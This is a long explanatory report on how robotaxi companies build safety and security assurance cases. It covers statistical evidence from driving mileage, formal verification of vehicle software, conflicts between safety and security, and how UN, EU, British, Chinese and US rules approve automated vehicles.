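Safety engineers call such doubts defeaters. Some contradict the sub-claim itself, as the corrupt employee does. Others, like the clear test scenes, break the link between the evidence and the sub-claim, which may still be true. A defeater can also discredit the evidence, for example if the testers' copy ran older software than the cars.

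The company can respond to a doubt by collecting more evidence, changing the system, narrowing the claim or accepting the risk in writing. If the doubt is about a corrupt employee, it could have software assign staff to cars, as Tesla does, so that nobody can pick a target.

The cars accept none of the dangerous paths in 600 tests, so the team can be 95% confident that they accept fewer than 0.5% (3 ÷ 600) of such paths, provided that the tests resemble real requests. Because they may not, the team repeats the test with scenes that had confused the software. The cars accept six of 200 dangerous paths, which shows that the sub-claim is false. The engineers now limit a car to 5 miles an hour while it follows advice. At that speed it needs about 1.5 metres to stop, with half a second of delay and firm braking. The team rewrites the sub-claim to say that a car following advice can stop before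 it hits anything that its sensors detect two metres ahead. It needs another sub-claim to cover traffic rules, since a Waymo has passed a stopped school bus on a remote employee's wrong advice.

The easiest response to the outage is to narrow the top claim to 50 cars. Waiting times rise abruptly once cars send more requests than the staff can answer, so a successful rehearsal with 50 cars is weak evidence that the staff could handle 500.

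The team will also usually be less sure of all its sub-claims together than of each one. If it is 95% sure of each of the four, it can count on being only 80% sure that all four are true (100 − 4 × 5), unless it knows how the doubts are related. With 20 sub-claims the same calculation guarantees nothing, and a case for a whole vehicle has many more. This is one reason companies do not calculate a total. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk*, by Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues at Waymo (2025), says that nobody can currently add up the risks from such different sources in a purely numerical way, so people have to judge the evidence as a whole.

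### What the standards contribute

Someone building a case for a whole car needs help to avoid forgetting a type of harm. Five documents cover most of the ground between them. Each deals with a different reason why a car might fail to brake for a pedestrian:

| Document | What it covers | Why the car did not brake |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Faults in electrical and electronic parts | The camera lost power |
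| ISO 21448 | Systems that work as designed and still cause harm | Low sun blinded a camera that worked perfectly |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | AI components | The training pictures showed hardly anyone in a wheelchair |
| ISO/SAE 21434 | Attacks | Somebody fed the sensors false signals |
| UL 4600 | The whole argument | The team had studied each cause but never checked whether its list was complete |

ISO 26262 rates each hazard on severity (up to 3 points), exposure, meaning how often the car is in a situation where the fault matters (up to 4), and controllability, meaning how well the people involved could still avoid harm (up to 3, where 3 means hardly at all). If no rating is zero, a sum of 7 puts the hazard in the lowest of four integrity levels, A, and a sum of 10 puts it in the strictest, D. For example, a braking fault scores 9, for level C, if it could kill (3), matters in everyday driving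 (4) and most drivers could handle it (2). A robotaxi has no driver to handle it, so controllability rises to 3 and the same fault scores 10, for level D. The score might be lowered if the driving software can handle the fault by itself, but *Building a Credible Case for Safety* (Favarò, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues, 2023), which describes Waymo's method, reports that engineers are still discussing how to count this.

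ISO 21448 sorts driving situations by whether they are dangerous and whether the developers know about them. Developers can redesign the car for the dangerous situations they know. They have to search for the unknown ones in simulators and on roads, and one sign of progress is that new dangerous situations turn up less often. Waymo tracks that rate as part of its release decision. However, a falling rate can also mean that the search has become repetitive.

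ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, is a publicly available specification, which ranks below a full standard. It extends the ideas of ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to trained models. Engineers don't write a trained model's behavior line by line, so much of the evidence concerns the data, such as whether the training pictures cover the full range of people the car will meet. The rated list of threats comes from applying ISO/SAE 21434, which also requires a cybersecurity case.

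UL 4600, from the American safety organisation UL, was first published in 2020. It requires the argument to be "compelling, comprehensible, and valid" for a given use in a given environment, and includes long lists of things for the team to consider. It doesn't set a pass mark, and engineers couldn't derive one by themselves. ISO 26262 defines risk as unreasonable when it is unacceptable according to "valid societal moral concepts", so how much risk people will tolerate from a robotaxi is a political question as much as a technical one.

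The division between hardware, driving behaviour and daily operations does not match the way a company works. Favarò and colleagues warn in their 2023 paper against assigning a separate standard to each, since a security weakness can come from the design of a car or from the way its depot is run.

### How much the published cases contain about security

Aurora, the self-driving truck company, has put the top levels of its safety case on the web. The top claim is that its vehicles are acceptably safe to operate on public roads, and it has five sub-claims:

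- The vehicle is safe in normal operation.
- It is safe when something breaks.
- The company evaluates and corrects every potential safety problem that poses an unreasonable risk.
- The vehicle is safe in case of foreseeable misuse and unavoidable events.
- The company is trustworthy.

Each has further claims below it. One is that Aurora measures its safety indicators and uses them to monitor safety. Aurora lists test results, peer reviews, audits and assessments as possible evidence for such claims. Security has no sub-claim of its own at this level. It falls under misuse and unavoidable events, a phrase that does not mention attackers.

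Aurora published its *Driverless Safety Report 2025* (2025) shortly before it planned to launch driverless trucks, when its safety case for the route between Dallas and Houston was nearly complete. Three of the report's roughly 75 pages cover cybersecurity. They describe signed software, verified start-up, protected links to remote staff, limited access rights, a threat analysis of the whole system and periodic outside checks. The design is sensible, but the pages contain no results, such as how many serious flaws the outside checks found or how long the repairs took.

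Waymo has published its 12 criteria for releasing new driving software, but not the safety case itself or targets for any of the criteria. They include collision avoidance, compliance with traffic rules, conduct around pedestrians, and cybersecurity, which is covered in one paragraph. Waymo assesses security weaknesses by how difficult an attack would be and how bad its consequences would be, and considers the likelihood of an attempt only where that information exists. Weaknesses that pose a substantial risk are either analyzed in detail and repaired or referred to other people in the company for a decision.

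The paragraph assigns cybersecurity to the "architectural" layer, which consists of the vehicle, its sensors, its computers and their connections. Remote assistance and depots belong to the operational layer. Four other criteria cover all the layers. Placing cybersecurity in the architectural layer is hard to reconcile with the 2023 paper, which gives a malicious person gaining access to a car as an example of an operational hazard. Waymo probably reviews the security of its remote staff's accounts somewhere, since it described several protections to Senator Markey, but the criteria don't show where that evidence enters the decision.

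A specialist in charge of each method reports on the release, a committee of senior managers makes a recommendation, and a safety board approves the release. The board can also limit the mileage, the cities and the pace of the rollout. It weighs all the criteria together, and none formally takes priority. This is reasonable for driving ability, since a slightly worse result in one simulation may matter little if results are good everywhere else. It is riskier for security, because excellent driving doesn't make up for a weak update system. An intruder who controls the updates can replace the driving software. A company could require each release to meet its security criteria before anyone weighs the rest.

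Waymo (2025) also announced an audit of its safety case programme by TÜV SÜD, which examined its remote assistance. Like Tesla's certificate for ISO/SAE 21434, this audit is mainly evidence that the company follows an orderly process.

Companies have good reason to withhold security details that could help an attacker. But they could publish how many hours outside testers spent on the system, which parts the testers were allowed to attack, and how many serious findings remain open, because none of this would help anyone break in.

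### What driving can prove

Mileage is the most familiar evidence for a self-driving car. To see how much of it a company needs, suppose that deaths occur at a rate of *R* per mile, and that each mile is independent of the others. The chance of driving *n* miles without a death is then

(1 − *R*)ⁿ ≈ e^(−*Rn*)

The company wants to show, with confidence *C*, that its true rate is below *R*. It can do so if a fleet as dangerous as *R* would have been this lucky with a probability of at most 1 − *C*. Setting e^(−*Rn*) equal to 1 − *C* and solving for *n* gives

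*n* = −ln(1 − *C*) ÷ *R*

American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in the figures that Kalra and Paddock (2016) of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, used in *Driving to Safety*. At 95% confidence,

*n* = 2.996 ÷ 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles

A test fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at 25 miles an hour, would need about 12 and a half years. And this shows only that the cars are no worse than people. Measuring their death rate to within 20%, if it equals the human rate, takes

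1.96² ÷ (0.2² × 0.0000000109) ≈ 8.8 billion miles

so a maker cannot rely on test driving alone before it carries passengers.

Waymo has since driven about that first distance with passengers and without drivers. Sataua reports Waymo's analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026, in which its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. Waymo has not passed the test, however, because the 275 million miles must be free of deaths. In January 2025 a speeding car ran into vehicles waiting at a junction in San Francisco, including an empty Waymo, and one person was killed. The Waymo did not cause the crash, but the death counts because the human death rate includes all deaths, whoever was at fault. With one death, the distance needed rises to about 435 million miles.

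The evidence on injuries is much stronger because injuries are far more common. Loupia (2026), in *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*, reports 841 fewer injury crashes than expected from human drivers. Together with the 82% reduction, that means about 1,026 expected crashes and about 185 for Waymo. Chance alone could move a count of 185 by about 27 either way, which would put the reduction between 79% and 85%. The 1,026 is a larger source of uncertainty, since Waymo estimates it from average crash rates in the areas where it operates.

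An earlier release of the same data breaks down Waymo's 142 injury crashes by type and compares them with the 834 expected of human drivers. Waymo's cars had 6 crashes with pedestrians where human drivers would have had 81, and 13 collisions with other vehicles at junctions instead of 340. They did least well in front-to-rear crashes, with 73 instead of 139. These made up half of Waymo's injury crashes.

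An outside study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety also found a large reduction in crashes. It counted 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, a reduction of 68%, over roughly 50 million miles, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). The institute relied on Waymo for the mileage but made the comparison independently, so its agreement that the reduction is large is substantial evidence.

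### Why mileage does not bound the risk of attack

The formula assumes that the danger per mile is constant and that what happens in one mile doesn't affect the next. Both assumptions are reasonable for ordinary accidents but not for attacks, because attackers choose when to attack and can use one flaw against thousands of cars.

A calculation shows how little the safe miles reveal. Suppose that before any driving, engineers think there is a probability *q* that the fleet contains a certain dangerous flaw. Let *w* be the probability that nothing would have happened so far even if the flaw were there. After an uneventful period, the probability that the flaw exists is

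*q·w* ÷ (1 − *q* + *q·w*)

If *q* is 10% and a mechanical defect would kill someone every 50 million miles on average, then over 270 million miles *w* is e^(−5.4), or 0.0045, and the probability that the defect exists falls from 10% to 0.05%. For a security flaw with the same *q* that an attacker would have had only a 10% chance of using by now, *w* is 0.9 and the probability falls only to 9.1%. If the cars had driven ten times as far in the same period, the probability of the defect would shrink to almost nothing, but the probability of the security flaw would not change, because its *w* depends on what attackers know and want.

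More driving may even raise the chance of an attack, because a larger fleet is a more rewarding target for a ransom gang. Waymo also accumulated its safe miles over a series of software versions, and each update can introduce a flaw that earlier driving could not have revealed.

Mileage is still useful for measuring the side effects of security. Fleet operators soon learn how often an intrusion detector raises a false alarm or an update fails to install. Judging whether the defences would hold against a capable attacker relies on hired testers, hacking contests and, for some parts of the software, mathematical proof.

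### Evidence from proof

Testing checks a program on only some of its inputs, while a proof can cover all of them. For example, a small function might limit speed during remote movement by returning the requested speed or 2 miles an hour, whichever is lower. A request stored in 64 bits can have about 18 billion billion values, and trying them all at a billion tests a second would take 585 years. The proof needs only two cases. If the request is below 2, the function returns the request, and otherwise it returns 2, so the result never exceeds 2.

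Formal verification applies this kind of reasoning to real software, and a computer checks every step. Engineers first have to write a specification, which states precisely what the software should do.

The best-known example is seL4, a kernel, the innermost part of an operating system, which keeps a computer's programs apart from one another. In 2009 Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues reported in *seL4* a proof that the kernel's roughly 8,700 lines of code behave exactly as specified. The proof took about 20 person-years, including developing tools and methods, compared with about two for designing and writing the kernel. It uncovered 144 errors in the code after ordinary testing had found 16.

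DARPA, the US military's research agency, then tested whether such software would protect a vehicle. Its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) programme rebuilt parts of the software of a small drone and of Boeing's Little Bird, a helicopter that can fly without a pilot. In 2015, a team of professional attackers had six weeks with the helicopter's systems. They started with control of one part of its computer, access that a real intruder would first have had to gain. According to Hartnett's *Hacker-Proof Code Confirmed* (2016), they could not reach the flight controls from there or disrupt the helicopter in any way.

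The helicopter's verified software did the job of a car's gateway. The test supports the claim that one compromised part need not compromise the whole vehicle. It was a single test of one design by one team, but the proofs behind the software do not depend on the attackers' skill, provided that the assumptions hold.

Those assumptions are where a proof can fail. In the speed limiter, they include the following:

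- The requested speed is in miles an hour. If another program sends metres per second, the car moves at 2 metres a second, or 4.5 miles an hour.
- The translation from source code to the chip's instructions is correct, and the chip works as its manual describes.
- No other program can send commands to the wheels.
- A speed of 2 miles an hour is safe, which no proof about the code can establish.

The original seL4 proof similarly assumed that the chip, a small amount of low-level code and the compiler that translated the source code were correct. Later work removed the assumption about the compiler for one type of processor. *Resilience and Fault Tolerance in Cyber-Physical Systems*, Bulusu's survey of software-controlled machines, lists mismatches between formal models and the actual software among the field's four main gaps. For example, a controller that is provably stable when measurements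 arrive on schedule can become unstable when the operating system runs late. In another of the survey's examples, sound made a drone's motion sensor report rotations that were not happening, and the drone lost control even though its software worked as intended.

Cost was the other obstacle, and AI has reduced it sharply. In October 2026 Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced that the AI model Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries, in some cases after fixing errors it found. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes one of these proofs, which shows that test programs built from a library for RISC-V chips cannot crash with a memory error, for any input up to a set size, as long as they do only one thing at a time. This property is narrower than the one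 proved for seL4, but memory errors are among the most common ways into a system, so excluding them from the code that reads radio messages would close many routes into a car.

For vehicle makers, the difficult part is now writing the specification. Engineers can state exactly what a gateway, a signature check or a limit on a train's movement should do, so these are good candidates for proof. They have no comparable definition of a pedestrian, so nobody can prove that a camera model recognises every one. Interlocking, which keeps conflicting train routes apart, suits proof particularly well, and railways used formal methods on signalling software long before carmakers showed much interest. In an assurance case, a proof is very strong evidence for a narrow sub-claim, and its assumptions should be listed beside it as doubts.

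### When safety and security conflict

Security engineers want to fix a flaw as soon as someone finds it, but safety engineers want to leave working software alone. Both have a valid concern, because a fix may introduce a new mistake, and attackers may find the flaw while the company tests. Suppose an urgent security fix has a 2% chance of containing a mistake that makes the car drive dangerously, and every two days of testing halve that chance. The chance of an attack might be 0.1% a day while the flaw is secret and 3% a day once it is published. The table adds the two risks using these invented numbers.

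| Days of testing | Flaw still secret | Flaw public |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0% | 2% |
| 2 | 1.2% | 7% |
| 6 | 0.9% | 17% |
| 14 | 1.4% | 35% |

About six days of testing is best if the flaw is secret, but if it is public, the company should send the fix at once, even though the fix may contain a mistake. This assumes that an attack and a driving mistake do equal harm. If the flaw only exposes passengers' names, the fix can wait for full testing even if the flaw is public.

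A company has better choices than these two if it prepares for them. It can block the route to the flaw on its servers, as Fiat Chrysler did in the mobile network for the Jeep, and take the time to test the fix. It can also switch off the affected function or suspend the service. Suspension is easier for robotaxi companies than for makers of private cars, because they can keep the whole fleet in the depot. Waymo's release criteria provide for a complete or partial suspension when a new danger appears, and its pause in freeway rides in November 2026 was a partial suspension.

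Machine-checked proofs could also ease the conflict. Once a gateway has a proof, a computer can check within hours or days whether the proved properties still hold after a repair, and people need to retest only what the proof doesn't cover.

Other conflicts concern what the vehicle should do in an emergency. Aurora's trucks send intrusion alarms to the system that handles faults, so an alarm can make a truck pull over. That is sensible if the intruder is real, but, as on the railways, someone could stop traffic with false alarms, and a truck stopped beside a fast road is a hazard. The response should therefore depend on what the intruder could reach. The truck should stop soon if the alarm concerns the brakes' network, but it can finish its trip if the alarm concerns a unit that cannot send commands to the driving system.

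Doors are another example of safety and security conflicting. Firefighters have to get into a burning robotaxi quickly, so the doors should be easy to open from outside, but a passenger alone at night wants them to stay locked. A car might unlock when it detects a crash or smoke, and otherwise only after staff have checked who is asking. This usually protects the passenger, but it delays rescuers when the sensors miss an emergency.

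Some conflicts between safety and security become harmless if the company deals with them before the car is on the road. For example, if a workshop fits a new brake unit with the wrong key, the unit will reject genuine commands from the driving computer. Letting the unit accept unverified commands as a fallback would remove the protection against forged ones. Instead, the car can test the keys before every trip and stay in the depot if they don't match, so the error causes a delay rather than a crash.

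Separate safety and cybersecurity teams may miss these conflicts. *Requirements for a Cybersecurity Case Approach*, by Cobos, Ruddle and Sabaliauskaite, proposes a cybersecurity case for connected and automated vehicles, modelled on the safety case. A separate document suits the specialists who write and review it, but the safety case could depend on a quick stop always being available while the cybersecurity case lists the stop command as something to restrict. Whether a company separates or combines the two cases, someone has to compare the assumptions in one with the measures in the other, and repeat the comparison after each change to either.

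### Do such cases only confirm what their authors believe?

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, has long criticised safety cases because people trying to show that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is. They will find some, since almost any system works most of the time. Trying to show how the system could kill someone leads engineers to look for different evidence.

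The history of the Nimrod, a British military patrol aircraft, supports her. In 2006 one caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board, although the type had recently received a safety case. Charles Haddon-Cave's official inquiry, *The Nimrod Review* (2009), found that the people involved had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway because it had flown for 30 years. They treated the case as paperwork, and it missed the danger that caused the fire.

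Waymo's engineers cite Leveson in their 2023 paper and concede that safety cases naturally tend towards this bias. They hoped that publishing their method would counter the belief that safety cases include only favourable evidence. The 2025 paper describes further precautions. A team led by certified safety experts writes the safety case, and none of its members developed or ran the methods described there. The methods' owners then check the text for errors, and another internal reviewer looks for bias. The paper adds that a single event has blocked a release or restricted the service, but it gives no examples.

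These precautions should catch honest mistakes and some wishful thinking. They are weaker against pressures that affect the whole company, such as a promised launch date, because the authors, the owners of the methods and the reviewer all work there. Publishing the method is also only a limited check. Favarò and colleagues describe their 2023 work as a methods paper, not a results paper, so outsiders can judge how Waymo argues but cannot look for evidence it may have left out.

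Defenders of safety cases answer the general criticism well by pointing out that the alternatives suffer from the same bias, only less visibly. A company that follows a checklist or trusts its engineers' experience also wants to launch, and it leaves no written argument for anyone to attack. A written case helps only if somebody does attack it, so the list of doubts deserves as much attention from a reviewer as the list of evidence. If no doubt ever changed the system, the claim or the launch date, the case has probably not been seriously challenged.

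A company can also measure how well its reviewers find errors. Someone outside the team plants 20 errors in a copy of the case, such as a test that used the wrong software version or an assumption that contradicts another chapter. If the reviewers find 12 of the 20 and 30 real errors, they are catching about 60%, so the case probably had 50 real errors and 20 of them remain. The estimate depends on how closely the planted errors resemble real ones. People who have attacked such systems should write them, because the authors' colleagues would tend to plant mistakes the company already looks for.

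## Getting approval to deploy

In much of the world, a government authority has to approve a vehicle before it can go on sale, even if the company is satisfied with its own assurance case. The European Union, Japan, South Korea and dozens of other members of a 1958 agreement apply common UN regulations and recognise each other's approvals, so a car approved in one member country can be sold in the others that apply the same regulation. Regulation 155 covers cybersecurity and Regulation 156 covers software updates. By June 2023, Regulation 155 applied in 58 countries and other parties to the agreement, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2023), a website that tracks UN vehicle rules.

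### The company first, then the car

Suppose the invented robotaxi company builds its own cars and wants to run them in Germany. Under Regulation 155, it needs a certificate for itself and an approval for the car.

The certificate covers the company's cybersecurity management system, meaning its processes and responsibilities for dealing with attacks. UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025) requires the company to show how it finds and rates risks, tests its vehicles, keeps the risk assessment current, watches for attacks and manages its suppliers. The certificate lasts at most three years, and the authority can withdraw it earlier. Britain's approval authority, the Vehicle Certification Agency, assesses companies through audits that include interviews as well as document reviews, according to its *Cyber Security and Software Updating*. A company that already follows ISO/SAE 21434 can reuse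 much of its work, because the standard's requirements closely match the regulation's.

The certificate covers the whole organisation, so a company with good processes and a badly designed car could get one. Vehicle type approval is supposed to catch the bad design. A vehicle type is a group of cars with the same essential electronics and external connections. The authority, or a testing organisation it appoints, reads the risk assessment, the maker's test results and the description of the defences. It then tests a car of that type to check that the documented defences are there. It tests only a sample of the defences, focusing on the risks the maker rated high.

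The authority must refuse approval if the maker overlooked a listed threat, left an identified risk without proportionate protection, tested too little or supplied too little information. Like the carmakers' standard, the regulation sets no common limit for acceptable risk. The invented company could leave the leak of camera pictures unfixed if it persuades the authority that this is proportionate.

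Authorities may therefore judge the same car differently. To limit this, each must show the others its methods and minimum levels before granting its first approval, and they have 14 days to comment.

In spring 2026, France, Germany, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Britain proposed that the same authority should issue both the certificate and the approval (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). At present, the authority that tests the car may never have examined how its maker works. Associations of carmakers and suppliers object that a company dealing with several authorities would need several certificates for one management system. They would rather let the authority approving the car request more information and refuse approval if it doesn't get enough. That would deal with most of the problem if authorities were willing to use these powers. The UN's cybersecurity group discussed the question in September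 without reaching agreement.

### The list of threats

An annex to Regulation 155 lists 30 threats in seven groups, with examples and defences. The vehicle maker has to consider every threat, plus any other relevant risk. The entries below matter most for a robotaxi.

| Threat | Defence named in the annex |
|---|---|
| Staff misuse the maker's servers | Controls against insiders |
| An attack stops a server that cars rely on | Recovery measures |
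| Someone sends the car forged messages, including false satellite positions | The car must verify messages |
| Someone sends malicious messages on the car's internal network | The maker should consider ways to detect them |
| Someone steals the keys for software updates | Controls on how the maker stores keys |
| Someone interferes with short-range radio or sensors | Controls on systems with remote access |

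The wording is stricter for messages from outside the car than for messages on the CAN bus. A car whose brakes obey any sender on that bus could therefore pass, if the maker justified its other protections.

The named defence against sensor interference doesn't fit well either, since an attacker can shine a laser at a scanner without remote access. In such cases the maker has to find another suitable defence. An altered road sign has no entry of its own, so the maker would have to add adversarial examples to its assessment itself, and the authority would have to notice if it did not.

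Another gap concerns companies that run robotaxis built by someone else. Regulation 155 makes the maker manage risks from its suppliers, but these companies are its customers, not its suppliers. Britain pointed out in April 2026 that an intruder in an operator's systems could send a car unauthorised requests. It proposed that makers identify these risks and tell operators how well to protect the workstations that connect to the driving system. The UN group asked for more work on the proposal in June and did not discuss it in September, according to the minutes listed by GlobalAutoRegs (2026). The gap matters less for Waymo, which operates its own fleet, than it would for a taxi firm that bought driverless cars.

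### Duties after approval

At least once a year, the maker must report new attacks to the authority and confirm that its defences still work. If the report or the response is inadequate, the authority can withdraw the maker's certificate. The maker must also fix weaknesses within a "reasonable timeframe", which the regulation does not define, so Kia's 64 days and Subaru's 16 hours might both qualify.

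The duties continue until the last car of the type is off the road. In May 2026 Germany asked what legal basis the duties have after production ends, and what happens if the maker no longer exists. The authority's strongest penalty is to withdraw an approval, which prevents new sales, so it does not threaten a maker that has already stopped selling the car.

Regulation 156 requires a similar certificate for the way a company manages software updates. Before sending an update, the company checks whether it affects anything the authority has approved, such as the brakes. If it does, the company may need an extension of the approval. An identification number links the car's software to the approvals that depend on it. In November 2026 Japan proposed making these numbers readable through the car's standard diagnostic port, which would help inspectors check that a car runs approved software.

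A retrained driving model also counts as new software. According to GlobalAutoRegs's (2026) summary of a UN paper on AI in vehicles, regulated safety systems do not learn on the road. The maker has to validate the retrained model and send it out as a controlled update.

These checks make sense for ordinary updates but can delay an urgent repair. In the earlier invented example, a public flaw left open for 14 days had a 35% chance of being attacked. The maker can avoid some of these delays by keeping security functions separate from approved ones, as some railway suppliers do.

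### Porsche withdraws the petrol Macan

In the EU, UN Regulation 155 has applied to new vehicle types since July 2022 and to existing types since July 2024. Porsche decided not to adapt the petrol version of its Macan, a sport utility vehicle launched in 2014. A spokesman confirmed in December 2023 that Porsche would end EU sales of the model the following spring because the changeover would cost too much (CarSifu's *Porsche to stop sales of Macan in EU due to cybersecurity rules* (2023)). In a statement quoted in Autocar's *Porsche Macan to stay in UK as EU sales end*, Porsche said "the main reason" was the EU's General Safety Regulation, the law that makes the UN requirements compulsory.

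Porsche also stopped making the petrol 718 Boxster and Cayman sports cars for Europe "due to cybersecurity guidelines" but continued making them for the rest of the world, a Porsche manager says in CarExpert's *The end is near for these petrol Porsches*. Complying would have meant redeveloping the electrical architecture, according to BusinessLIVE's *Cybersecurity laws kill some petrol Porsche models in EU* (2024). The high-performance Cayman GT4 RS was not affected, probably because the EU gives cars built in small numbers more time to comply.

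Porsche's deliveries fell by 16% in Germany and 13% in the rest of Europe in 2025, and the company gave the supply gaps for these petrol models as one of the reasons (Volkswagen Group's *Porsche delivers 279,449 sports cars to customers in 2025*). The petrol Macan was still popular in 2024, when Porsche delivered 64,517 of them worldwide despite having already ended EU sales.

The rules were less strict for models first approved before July 2024. The maker could show that it had adequately considered security during development, even if it had not used a certified management system, and it could use another defence where a listed one was technically impossible. Porsche evidently found these allowances insufficient, or not worth using for a ten-year-old model with an electric successor. Its decision is good evidence that some cars could not pass without expensive changes, but weaker evidence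 that the rules made cars more secure, because nobody has published a comparison showing that the cars still on sale are harder to attack. Porsche kept selling the old design elsewhere, including in Britain.

### The UN rules for automated driving

On 24 June 2026 the UN forum for vehicle regulations adopted its first rules for vehicles that drive themselves without a human ready to take over. The rules come in two versions with largely the same technical content. UN Regulation 185 belongs to the 1958 agreement, so other members recognise approvals granted under it. The other version, a Global Technical Regulation, belongs to a 1998 agreement that includes the United States and China. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains that this version is a template, and each country decides whether to put it into its own law.

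The rules cover systems from SAE level 3 upwards and have four main parts:

- The maker needs a safety management system that covers the vehicle's whole life, with internal and external audits.
- It must submit a safety case showing that the system poses no unreasonable risk and drives at least as safely as a competent and careful human.
- It must show that its simulations, track tests and road tests are credible.
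- After launch it must monitor the vehicles and report significant safety events.

The rules also require a recorder for safety-related data. They do not set numerical performance limits, according to Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*. The authority therefore has to judge a safety argument, whereas under older vehicle rules it could often measure a result.

For its testing to be credible, the maker must know, among other things, how far its simulator differs from reality. Suppose the simulator predicts that a car will stop in 22 metres, but the real car needs 25 on the track. A simulated stop with two metres to spare would then be a collision on the road. The maker has to find and correct such errors before the authority can rely on thousands of simulated trips.

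Draft guidance listed by GlobalAutoRegs (2026) also describes tests that the assessor can run. The assessor can choose scenarios based on the system's description and the claims in the safety case, and these can fall inside, at the edge of, or outside the conditions the system was designed for. If a car crashed during the maker's road tests, the maker must explain why and, if the driving system contributed, show what it has changed.

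### When the rules take effect

Reports differ on when Regulation 185 takes effect. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* gave "roughly one month" from adoption, and ERTICO (2026), a European partnership for transport technology, gave late July 2026. CLEPA, the suppliers' association, expected late 2026 or early 2027 in *Automated driving moves closer to deployment as UN adopts global safety framework* (2026).

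A formal notice from the United Nations (2026) settles the question in CLEPA's favour. It is dated 30 July 2026 and gives the members of the 1958 agreement six months to object. The regulation takes effect when that period ends, around 30 January 2027, unless more than one-fifth of them object. The agreement had at least 58 parties in 2023, so stopping the regulation would probably take 12 objections or more. The regulation was therefore not yet in force at the beginning of December 2026, and no maker could hold an approval under it.

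### How the rules deal with security

The new rules leave most security requirements to Regulations 155 and 156. They require makers to build in cybersecurity and the ability to update software, and to protect the data recorder against unauthorised access and manipulation. *The UN GTR for ADS* (2026), from AUTOCRYPT, a company that sells security products in this field, interprets the rules in the same way. It describes cybersecurity as a responsibility throughout the vehicle's life, consistent with the two older regulations.

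Security was still under discussion late in the drafting. Britain submitted draft provisions on cybersecurity and updates in October 2025 (GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2025)), three months before the UN working party approved the text. The UN's cybersecurity group still had a review of the provisions on its agenda in September 2026.

Draft guidance on reporting may turn out to matter more than the text it interprets. An earlier draft required makers to report any compromise of a safety-relevant control unit. The proposed wording covers any cybersecurity threat identified to such a unit (GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*). Authorities would learn of weaknesses before anyone exploited them, but they could also receive many minor reports. The proposal also removes a separate entry for manipulation of the channel that controls the driving system. Makers would probably still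 have to report many such cases as threats to a control unit, but bad advice sent from a stolen staff account might not count.

The drafters also postponed remote assistance and connectivity to a later round of work, so the invented company's main worry is only partly covered. Regulation 155 covers its servers and staff accounts, but the new rules do not yet include detailed requirements for what remote staff may do or how quickly they must answer, both of which mattered in San Francisco's blackout.

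Countries outside the 1958 agreement have less to rely on. In 2021 the UN group drafted recommendations on cybersecurity and software updates for members of the 1998 agreement (GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Recommendations on uniform provisions concerning cyber security and software updates* (2021)). These recommendations are not binding, so a country that adopts only the new driving rules must add its own security requirements.

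### Who checks what

| | Before launch | Security requirements | After launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | A national authority approves the vehicle type | Regulations 155 and 156 | Reports to the authority, which can withdraw approval |
| Britain | Approval, then authorisation as self-driving and a licence for some operators, once the new system starts | Partly left to secondary rules | Investigation and penalties |
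| United States | The maker certifies the car; states may require permits | No federal cybersecurity standard, but a ban on certain foreign parts | Federal investigation and recalls; states can suspend permits |
| China | The government admits vehicle types after tests | A mandatory national standard | The government can suspend permits |

The EU has had its own approval rules for fully automated vehicles since 2022, which at first allowed only 1,500 vehicles of each type per year. Inside Global Tech expects the EU to adopt Regulation 185 soon after the UN process ends. EU approval covers the vehicle, but member states still decide whether and where a driverless taxi service may operate.

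Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a vehicle needs authorisation as self-driving as well as type approval. The government grants this authorisation only if the vehicle can drive safely and legally, at least as well as careful and competent human drivers. A company becomes legally responsible for how the vehicle drives, and journeys without a responsible person on board need a licensed operator. Britain can use the licence to set security requirements for operators, which Regulation 155 does not do. Much of the detail depends on secondary rules. The government planned pilot services from spring 2026 and the full system for the second half of 2027.

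China tests more concrete security features. Its mandatory standard GB 44495 combines an audit of the company's security management with technical requirements and test methods for areas such as external connections and software updates. It has applied to new vehicle types since January 2026 and will apply to existing ones from January 2028. A separate mandatory standard for automated driving, GB 44721, was published on 30 July 2026 and applies to new types from July 2027. It requires a level 4 car in trouble to stop in a safe area, at the roadside or in its lane, depending on how serious the failure is. Baidu's cars stopped in the middle of roads in Wuhan four months before the standard was published. China's delegate to the UN said that the national rules build on the global text but are more detailed (GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026)).

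In the United States, carmakers certify their own cars to federal standards. Those standards have to be specific and objective, so it is difficult to turn a safety case into one. NHTSA, the federal regulator, asked for comments on the global template in January 2026, but Sidley thinks the country almost certainly won't put the text into its own regulations. If it doesn't, it is expected to explain why to the UN in writing, according to NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026).

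A car without a steering wheel or pedals may not fit standards written for human drivers, so its maker needs an exemption. Amazon's robotaxi company Zoox received a two-year exemption in summer 2026. Tesla put its Cybercab on the streets of Austin, Texas, without going through that process, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened an investigation. *Musk's Robotaxis Under Investigation For Dodging Safety Standards* (Bode, 2026), a sharply critical commentary, quotes former acting NHTSA head Ann Carlson calling Tesla's conduct "gobsmacking". An investigation after launch can lead to the cars' removal from the road, but only after the public has shared the road with them. Neither the exemption nor the investigation is a security approval.

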